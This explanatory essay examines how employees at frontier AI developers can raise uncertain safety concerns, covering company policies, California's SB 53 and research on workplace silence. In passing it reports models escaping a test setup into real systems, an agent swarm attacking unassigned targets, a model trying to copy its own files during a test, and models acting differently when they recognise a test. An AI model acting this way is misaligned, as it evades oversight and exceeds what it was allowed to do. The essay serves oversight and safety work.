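# Channels for uncertain safety concerns inside AI developers

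## What a gray-area safety concern is

A gray-area safety concern is a worry that something may be unsafe, held by someone who is unsure of the facts, how serious they are, or whether they break any rule. In AI, these concerns arise mostly inside frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff see raw test results and unreleased models before anyone else. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), an analysis of American law, argues that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

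Frontier developers write their own rules for severe risks and publish them as safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For many concerns, a framework is the closest thing to a rulebook because few laws apply. In a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn", current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold).

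An employee who wants a concern investigated needs a channel, meaning any route to a person with the authority to act on it. The first step is usually a manager. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey form for AI companies, lists eight possible recipients: a manager, a board member or committee, an ethics or whistleblowing officer, a chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources, an independent outside party, and a public authority. The list omits the safety team, the researchers who test models for dangerous behavior, though they are probably best able to check a technical concern.

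Some companies also have a hotline, such as the Integrity Line that OpenAI opened in April 2024, which takes anonymous reports around the clock. Boards also have a role. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can require the company to reduce a risk, according to *Sept 2026 Update* (2026), a report on OpenAI's restructuring by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Every route begins with an intake, which covers what the employee has to supply, who receives it, and what happens as a result.

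Retaliation is harm done to someone's job, standing or prospects because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a worse performance review or a quiet removal from an interesting project also counts, and is much harder to prove. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports employees of frontier developers, gives the example of Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google. According to AIWI, Gebru had a manager's approval before executives blocked publication, and Google then pushed her out.

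### Three separate uncertainties

Sometimes it is unclear whether the suspected problem happened at all. Suppose a new model scores surprisingly well on a safety test, and an engineer suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data. If they did, the score is very weak evidence that the model is safe. But the engineer has no access to the training data and so can't check.

An employee can also be sure that something happened but have little idea how much harm it points to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had escaped from a test setup and got into real computer systems without permission (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). In the OpenAI case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's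 chief executive, Amodei, grants that the swarm hurt nobody, did minimal economic damage and is easy to dismiss. But he argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe, and he fears that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the entire internet. The facts support both readings, and an employee who had noticed an early sign of such behavior would have had no way to tell whether it was a minor fault or a warning of catastrophe.

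An employee may also be unsure whether the company has broken any rules. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets it past its safeguards), will plan and execute cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, and it misstates the test results in public. An employee who knows this has good reason to think it grave, but in mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold said it was "at the very least highly uncertain" whether it was illegal. Both specialize in the subject, so an engineer is unlikely to be able to tell.

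One such doubt is enough to put a concern in the gray area, and several doubts compound. Suppose an employee thinks it 60% likely that an event happened, 50% likely that it is serious if it did, and 50% likely that a serious event of this sort breaks a rule. The chance of a serious event that breaks a rule is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. The chance of a serious event, whether or not it breaks a rule, is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A channel that accepts only reports of rule-breaking would therefore exclude half of the risk this employee sees.

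### Misconduct, incidents, disagreements and whistleblowing

In a misconduct allegation, the reporter claims that someone broke a rule, and the recipient has to find out whether that is true and decide what to do about the person. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "Potential Misconduct" first among the kinds of concern, though it also invites staff to speak up about safety decisions. The engineer with the suspicious test score has no culprit to name, since test questions can leak into training data by accident. To use a misconduct channel, the engineer would have to accuse the colleagues who built the dataset, which is a bad way to find out whether it contains test questions. An investigator who finds that nobody broke a policy can also close the case without correcting the worthless score.

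Incident reports start from an event, with a date, a system and some damage. Someone with only a suspicion can't fill in those fields and will tend to wait until they can, by which time the warning has lost most of its value. Ranking by damage also causes a problem at triage, when reports are first sorted by urgency. The Hugging Face incident would have ranked near the bottom if it had been sorted purely by the harm it did.

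A gray-area concern is harder to distinguish from disagreement with a decision. Someone who disagrees has roughly the same facts as the decision-maker but weighs them differently, so the decision-maker can fairly hear the objection, give reasons and stop there. A gray-area concern may include information the decision-maker never heard. Employees often can't tell which of the two they have, because they don't know what information the people approving a launch had. A manager who treats every worry as a complaint about a decision will therefore miss new information.

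External whistleblowing takes a concern outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator or the press. It is hard to take back, and someone who is unsure is poorly placed to meet the legal tests for protection. Bullock and Arnold examined the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the government or inside their company. They concluded that the bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms or disclosures to the media. An employee who can't yet say whether anything happened will struggle to show that a danger is specific.

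People also tend to go outside the company only after trying internal channels. This happened in all six cases AIWI examined where the whistleblower's identity is public, and some change at the company followed each time. The sample is badly skewed, because a person whose manager listened and fixed the problem never becomes a public case, so it can't be used to estimate how often internal channels fail. For the stage before either step, AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service for AI employees who are unsure whether what they see is cause for concern and do not want to disclose confidential information.

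### Four test cases

An evaluator watches a model do something alarming in a safety test, such as trying to copy its own files to another machine. The evaluator runs the test again and the model behaves normally. The first result may have come from a bug in the test software, but a clean rerun is weak evidence of that because a language model's output is partly random. If the model does this once in every 100 runs, twenty reruns will all come out clean about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). If similar conditions then came up a million times in real use, the model would do it about ten thousand times.

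Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, calling that recognition "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". So the evaluator has a real gray-area concern, but a strict standard of proof would exclude it. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a program for outside researchers, covers one class of attack, in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent, only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time. That seems fair for outsiders who want a reward, but too strict for employees such as the evaluator.

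Suppose a team ends a safety test after six days, when it should run for ten, because the launch date has arrived. An employee who notices is certain that the test was cut short, but nobody knows what the other four days would have shown. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the wording of the safety framework and on whether someone approved an exception. A misconduct investigator would check whether the framework sets a length for the test and, if it doesn't, would stop there. The case could also be a plain disagreement, if the executives knew what the missing days were for and launched anyway. But if they had heard only that testing was complete, the employee can tell them something they didn't know.

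The remark over lunch is the hardest of the four to describe and may be the easiest to resolve. A colleague mentions that someone has switched off a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The colleague could be wrong. If the remark is true, there may be an explanation. The filter may be off only on a test server where it protects nobody, a better filter may have replaced it, or someone senior may have approved the change. The listener doesn't know which, but an engineer with access to the system's settings could probably find out in minutes. The listener therefore needs an informal inquiry, which is a question put to a recipient without starting a formal process. A formal report would put the colleague's name on record over a passing remark, and if it went to a hotline run by compliance staff, they would still have to find an engineer to check.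 Once someone has checked, the concern leaves the gray area because the company knows whether it has an incident to deal with.

The last kind of concern is that a whole company is moving too fast. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 is a well-documented case. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. By his own account, only the last four months were at Anthropic, and he left two months before his equity there would have vested. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reported, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

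But Coxon had no breach to report. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* cites a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The race is public knowledge and Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about how bad the outcome will be. His concern barely meets the definition of a gray-area concern, and it fits existing categories poorly. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organization's AI incident monitor, is labeled "incident or hazard", although the only event was his resignation.

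Probably no intake could have settled Coxon's worry in the form he gave it. A recipient can help an unsure employee by finding something out or by passing on something the leadership doesn't know, and in this case the leadership knew. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon said that conversations about the big risks came up around a couple of times a week wherever one worked in the company. One of his posts, reproduced in paddo's blog commentary *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), describes the stakes at Anthropic as "well-understood". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. In it, he attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face incident and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build the next generation of AI. Coxon told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial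 step" towards what he had been asking for.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, according to paddo. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still held that a pause was infeasible and undesirable. Reviewing the facts would not resolve that disagreement. Of the three steps in Amodei's plan, Anthropic could take only one by itself, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The other two depend on rival companies and governments. Anthropic could slow its own work without asking anyone, but that is a strategic decision well above the authority of whoever reads the intake form.

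Neither Mills nor ABC News reports whether Coxon had raised any of this formally inside Anthropic, so his resignation is weak evidence about how well the company's channels work. One of his fears, that a company under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process", could have been useful to report through a channel. A good recipient could have asked him which steps he had in mind, who would notice if a team skipped one, and whom that person should tell. Then the employee who sees a ten-day test end on day six would know where to report it.

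## What OpenAI, Anthropic and California law offer someone who is unsure

Suppose the employee who saw a ten-day safety test end on day six works at OpenAI. The model has launched, and the employee still doesn't know whether the early stop mattered or broke a rule. OpenAI's current rules for raising concerns, dated January 12, 2026, divide reports into separate tracks for misconduct and AI safety concerns.

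### OpenAI's two tracks

The shortened test could belong on either track. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern. The right track therefore depends largely on whether someone broke the rule on purpose, which the employee cannot know. The choice matters because OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently.

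| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Normal discussion at work, with Compliance or the Integrity Line as additional routes |
| What reviewers try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Acknowledgment | Within 2 business days, as a target | No deadline |
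| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI is most welcoming to unsure staff on its misconduct track. It asks those who aren't sure whether something is misconduct to "tell us anyway", because early reports help stop problems from growing. It also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. That is reasonable, since nobody could investigate a report that said only "something seems off with the testing". But OpenAI gives no example of a report that is too vague, so an unsure person has to guess whether theirs has enough detail. The employee in this case can name the test, the day it stopped and the launch date, which is probably enough, but someone who only heard a remark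 over lunch would have much less to report. Compliance can send questions through the Integrity Line, even to an anonymous reporter, and the answers could make a vague report possible to investigate if someone takes the time to ask.

OpenAI prefers that staff handle safety concerns through normal discussion because, it says, resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". This makes sense, since the people who ran the test know more about it than Compliance does, and one of them might explain the early finish in five minutes. Managers are also explicitly required to listen and to escalate issues promptly. But discussion works badly if the person to ask is the one who cut the test short, and OpenAI is unclear about when an employee may skip it. In one passage it asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion and collaboration are failing to address, but in another it lets them go to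 Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time". A cautious employee could easily read the first passage as requiring them to try discussion first.

OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people behind it had good intentions, sound reasons and a meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That's sensible advice for someone who was present when the decision was made, but the employee with the shortened test wasn't and so can't answer the question.

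Once a safety concern reaches Compliance, the team consults subject experts and tries to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information. For a gray-area concern, this is much more useful than asking whether someone broke a rule. If the executives believed that testing was complete, a competent review should discover their mistake, and Compliance can take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But if the executives knew that four days of testing were missing, Compliance can conclude that the proper people made a business decision and close the matter without requiring anyone to finish the test.

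OpenAI's deadlines seem to favor the less urgent reports. A report of expense fraud should be acknowledged within two business days, but there is no deadline for a report that a model already in public use may be dangerous. This gives an employee who wants a prompt answer a reason to present a safety concern as an accusation against a colleague. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts the new deadlines among the policy's major improvements but doesn't mention that OpenAI sets them only for misconduct.

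AIWI's assessment is otherwise mostly favorable. It made 13 recommendations after reviewing OpenAI's three-page policy from 2024, and it judges that the 13-page replacement at least partly meets eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. In January 2026 it called the new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. The remaining gaps it found include the lack of an appeal process and of a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. So if Compliance closes the case of the shortened test without finding out what the missing days were for, the employee has no obvious place to take the concern inside the company.

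### Asking an outsider

The employee might prefer to ask an independent evaluator whether six days of testing were enough, but that is risky at OpenAI. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes unauthorized disclosure to third parties. Staff may go to a regulator, Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company first, but an outside evaluator is not a public authority, even if it works with OpenAI.

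At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers deny this. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

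*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives more detail. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and that she reported this within minutes. Koch leads AIWI, and the piece is openly hostile to OpenAI. OpenAI has offered little public evidence for its version.

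The three researchers say their dealings with outsiders never went beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI evidently disagreed, and an outsider can't tell who is right. If experienced safety staff can end up in such a dispute, an unsure colleague should get written permission before discussing a confidential test with an evaluator.

### Anthropic's questions and reports

At Anthropic, the same employee would first have to ask a narrower question: whether the shortened test breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic first published its policy for reporting such breaches in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because Anthropic covers other misconduct and lawbreaking in separate policies that it had not published. Under the December version, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool.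 Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy and was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic released a revision internally in February 2026 and posted it on March 24. It is the latest version in Anthropic's update log, whose last entry is dated May 26. The revision added reporting routes, including a simple one by email. It also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, without alleging one. Anthropic promised a route through Slack, the workplace chat program, but there is no public sign that it exists. Neither the July 2026 edition of the Responsible Scaling Policy nor Anthropic's July summary of its employee channels mentions one.

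Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires the company to investigate a formal report promptly, correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and the findings. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, whether substantiated or not. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

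All these duties begin when Anthropic receives a "report". On that wording, an informal inquiry doesn't oblige the company to investigate, keep a record or tell the board. This is what makes it cheap to ask, and it also means that a careless answer may leave no trace. (How to grade concerns between a question and a formal objection is a design problem in its own right.)

A formal report can be simple. When Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer, before Kaplan, staff using the anonymous line described their concern in writing and could attach supporting documents. They received a random password so they could log back in to add information and exchange messages. They could use the line from a personal device and after leaving the company. For the shortened test, a few sentences giving the model, the dates and the relevant part of the policy would probably be enough.

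The relevant part of Anthropic's policy is harder to find than it used to be. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An employee who had noticed the late finish could have reported a clear breach, because the policy set a specific interval. Version 3.4 is much less specific about testing. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and it relies instead on a strong overall argument for safety. It may have good technical reasons for this, since fixed tests go out of date quickly. But ending a test four days early may now breach nothing, even if those days mattered, and a channel for noncompliance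 would then be the wrong place to report it.

Anthropic gives staff a way to check some of the facts behind a concern. It shares final, unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. If a Risk Report gave the test's length as ten days, the employee would know that the company had published or circulated a false statement, and the concern would be much firmer. If the report gave the true length and explained why six days were enough, the employee might have nothing left to report.

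The Responsible Scaling Officer is an obvious person to ask because the officer interprets the policy. But the officer also approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, and may have approved this launch. Version 3.4 gives staff more than one possible recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This may be a smaller change than it looks, because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was already the board's contact for these reports when McCandlish was the officer.

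Anthropic publishes fewer details about how to raise concerns that fall outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists two other main channels: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The evaluator who saw a model try to copy its own files, and then couldn't reproduce it, would probably have to use the forum. Anthropic's public summary doesn't specify who must read posts there or set a deadline for replies. The evaluator could also ask informally whether the behavior bears on the Responsible Scaling Policy. That seems the better option, because the question would go to someone whose job is to answer it.

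### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Neither employees of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI nor outsiders can make this comparison in advance. AIWI found in January 2026 that none of the three had published its whistleblowing policy. In December 2025, it had said more cautiously that these companies and the French developer Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks developers about their internal policies, but the answers are the companies' own descriptions and don't give employees a text they can hold the company to.

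Companies that haven't published their policies may still have reporting channels. American law has long required listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to let employees report doubts about accounting anonymously, but that is little use to someone with doubts about a model. AIWI thinks it unlikely that the unpublished systems are stronger than OpenAI's. This is plausible, because a company with a good policy has good reason to publish it, but it is a guess. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to run a channel for one class of safety concern, whether or not they publish their policies.

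### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its channel requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

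For the employee with the shortened test, that duty to comply means that stopping on day six may be illegal as well as unwise if the company's published framework promises a ten-day test. At OpenAI it could then count as misconduct, because the misconduct track covers any violation of law related to AI safety, intentional or not. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, which misstated its test results in public, would now quite possibly be breaking the law in California.

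Anthropic has two frameworks, which complicates reporting. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone may therefore fall under Anthropic's reporting policy but outside SB 53. An engineer can hardly be expected to know which framework covers a missing test day.

SB 53 reserves the anonymous channel for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator clearly qualifies. An engineer who prepares training data and suspects that test questions have leaked into it may not, even though that engineer is well placed to notice. The act gives contractors no right to use the channel. Companies can open their channels to more people, and AIWI points out that OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous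 line to covered employees.

A covered employee can use the channel to report a violation of the act, such as a failure to follow the published framework, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control. An employee who fears that a model will give dangerous medical advice to a few people at a time would struggle to show that the concern qualifies.

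Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. So a concern that the recipient quietly dismissed should still reach people who can reopen it.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notice to employees of their rights that SB 53 requires. It also found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law binds it either way. But OpenAI tells staff that the review of a concern on its safety track isn't a formal investigation, which fits awkwardly with the act's requirement of monthly updates on an investigation. An employee whose concern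 falls under SB 53 has good reason to mention the act in the report, because OpenAI's own policy promises only a message when the review is over.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a stricter standard for protection against retaliation than for using the channel. To use the channel, a covered employee must believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a qualifying danger or violation, which in ordinary legal usage means believing it honestly. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" it, so there must also be facts that would lead a sensible person to the same belief. An employee who has an honest suspicion but little evidence can therefore use the channel but might not be protected.

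For example, suppose the person who heard the remark over lunch works on incident response and is therefore a covered employee. They take the remark to mean that the bioweapons filter is off in the public version of the model, and report this through the anonymous channel that afternoon. They are entitled to use the channel because their belief is honest and the possible harm is large enough.

But only three people were at lunch, so a manager works out who must have sent the report, decides that the listener spreads rumors, and moves them to duller work. The listener sues. SB 53 helps them prove motive. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the listener must first show that the report was protected, and their only evidence of the danger was one secondhand sentence.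 The company's lawyers will list the innocent explanations and say that the listener checked none of them.

The listener could still win, because being wrong does not in itself remove protection. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a case about an inspector who said that his employer shipped defective aircraft parts, the California Supreme Court held that an employee need not prove an actual violation and that "reasonably based suspicions" were enough. A court might well read SB 53 the same way. But the suspicion still needs a basis, and a passing remark probably doesn't provide one. The case would be much stronger if the listener had seen a settings page with the filter marked "off", even if the page later turned out to be for a test server.

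SB 53 also protects covered employees who, instead of using the anonymous channel, tell someone with authority over them or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They still need reasonable cause to be protected. An informal question to one of these people might count as a protected disclosure, but only if the facts behind it meet that standard.

OpenAI's own promise is wider than the law. It protects anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". This requires the employee to believe much less than SB 53 does. An employee can reasonably think that someone should check whether a bioweapons filter is off, even if it probably isn't, so the listener would very likely be covered.

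The wider promise is harder to enforce. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that would make the promise enforceable beyond what the law already requires, and most American technology companies keep the right to dismiss staff at will. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, which leaves room to punish someone through a performance review. Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance and describes their internal reports as legally protected. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for that description before evaluating the policy. It generally advises people to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. That is sound advice for someone who has evidence of a coming catastrophe, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know whether a filter is on.

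### The EU, New York and federal law

Of the European Union, New York and the US federal government, the EU offers the most to people who are unsure. Its whistleblower directive covers "reasonable suspicions" about actual or potential breaches, and it was due to extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act in August 2026. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff accordingly protects good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how the law applies. New York's general labor law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity breaks no law and does not threaten 50 casualties. New York has also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027. At the federal level, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and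 Koch, 2026) describes three proposals pending on August 20, 2026: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill that would also cover contractors, and a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The paper argues that the "substantial and specific" danger standard in the first two is considerably broader than SB 53's test of catastrophe, and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe. But it would still require a reasonable belief, so the listener from the lunch table could fail that test as well. Existing federal law helps little, because it mostly protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The main protection for people who report securities fraud, under the Dodd-Frank Act, does not cover someone who has reported only inside the company. According to Koch, the accord that the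 White House reached with AI developers in late September 2026 left the companies to police themselves. President Trump described its commitments as "morally binding".

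## Why people keep uncertain concerns to themselves

The person who heard over lunch that someone had switched off a safeguard can also say nothing. That takes no effort and accuses nobody, and most people have probably done something like it at work. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important.

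The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the 85% figure is a poor estimate for employees in general. Their reasons for staying silent are more useful, and most of them gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a bad label or image | 30% |
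| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

One person makes up 2.5 percentage points here, so the exact order means little.

People keep gray-area concerns to themselves mainly for four reasons: they fear the consequences, they expect that nothing will change, they doubt their own judgment, and they assume that someone better placed has already noticed. Milliken and colleagues didn't ask how sure people were of their facts, but there are good reasons to think that being unsure strengthens all four.

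### Fear of consequences

More of the interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" than feared losing their job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that coworkers trust a labeled person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then gets less information and help, does worse work, and ends up looking like a bad colleague. This can happen without any decision by a manager, so a policy against retaliation can do little to prevent it.

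Being unsure makes the fear of speaking up more reasonable, because the drawbacks come whether or not the concern is real, while the credit comes only if it is. If an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that test questions leaked into the training data, raising the concern could do the company a great service, but colleagues will most likely spend a day checking their dataset, find nothing, and remember who asked them to check.

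Some people also keep quiet out of consideration for others. One interviewee didn't want to make a predecessor look bad just before retirement. When a concern is uncertain, the person it implicates may well have done nothing wrong, so keeping quiet can seem decent as well as safe.

### Expecting nothing to change

A quarter of the interviewees thought speaking up would be pointless. One man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues shared his frustration with a faulty system, but "nobody in Texas is responding". NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies in which Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. The studies were a laboratory experiment, a survey of health care workers, and a survey across many industries. The experiment is valuable because a survey can't easily show whether feeling powerless causes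 silence or results from it.

A vague concern is also easier for the recipient to ignore. Thanking someone for passing on a rumor and then forgetting about it is easier than ignoring a screenshot that shows a bioweapons filter is off in the public version of a model. Employees know this, and OpenAI confirms it by warning that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

The response to a vague concern is also often hard to see. Suppose the listener reports the rumor, someone checks the filter and finds it on, and nobody tells the listener. To the listener, this looks the same as a report that nobody read. So a recipient who investigates every report but keeps the results private can still convince staff that reporting is useless.

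### Doubt about one's own judgment

Inexperience, short tenure or low rank was the most common reason given in the interviews. Milliken and colleagues treat these as background conditions that make people expect worse consequences from speaking up and fear that nobody will take them seriously. They probably also make people less sure of their own judgment. A new hire who thinks a safety test looks wrong has to consider that it may be normal for such tests.

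Some people drop a concern before they get as far as weighing the risks. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted and rarely examine. They began with interviews at a large corporation. HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, an article by Edmondson, puts the number at more than 230 employees, from all levels of a multinational high-tech company. Detert and Edmondson then used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and in two further studies they developed questionnaires for five of them:

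- The boss feels ownership of current practices and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for personality, attitudes and working conditions. People held back useful suggestions as well as bad news, which a careful calculation of danger does not easily explain.

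The rule about solid data is the worst of the five for uncertain concerns, because an unsure employee usually has neither solid data nor a solution. Someone who follows the rule will drop the concern without considering whether their manager would want to hear it, so a friendly manager may help less than one would hope.

Managers may still be able to weaken such beliefs over time. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and found that teammates tend to share these beliefs. Their results are consistent with open managers weakening the beliefs, which in turn weakens people's motives for silence. But they couldn't follow the teams over time, so they don't know whether open managers changed anyone's beliefs.

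Edmondson, a Harvard professor who first studied the problem in hospital nursing teams, is better known for the idea of psychological safety. McGrath quotes the formal definition, which is a belief shared by a team's members that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". An interpersonal risk is anything that might make others think less of you. In an interview with the Federal Judicial Center, Edmondson gave the example of someone who wants to say "I'm not quite sure what to do here" but keeps quiet for fear of looking incompetent. Anyone who raises a gray-area concern honestly also has to admit to being unsure.

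Psychological safety seems to help people speak up even when they lack confidence in what they know. Edmondson's article in HR Magazine describes research at several American manufacturing and service companies in which Enno Siemsen and colleagues found this effect. But psychological safety is a property of a team, so an evaluator who saw a model try to copy its own files might happily tell the people at the next desk and still not dare to tell a compliance officer they have never met. If the team has no authority over the launch, the concern then won't reach the people who do.

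### Assuming that someone better placed has noticed

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Other students sat in eight groups of three. If each had been as likely to act as someone sitting alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody reported it in only three of the eight. In a third version, each student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, and only one student in ten reported it.

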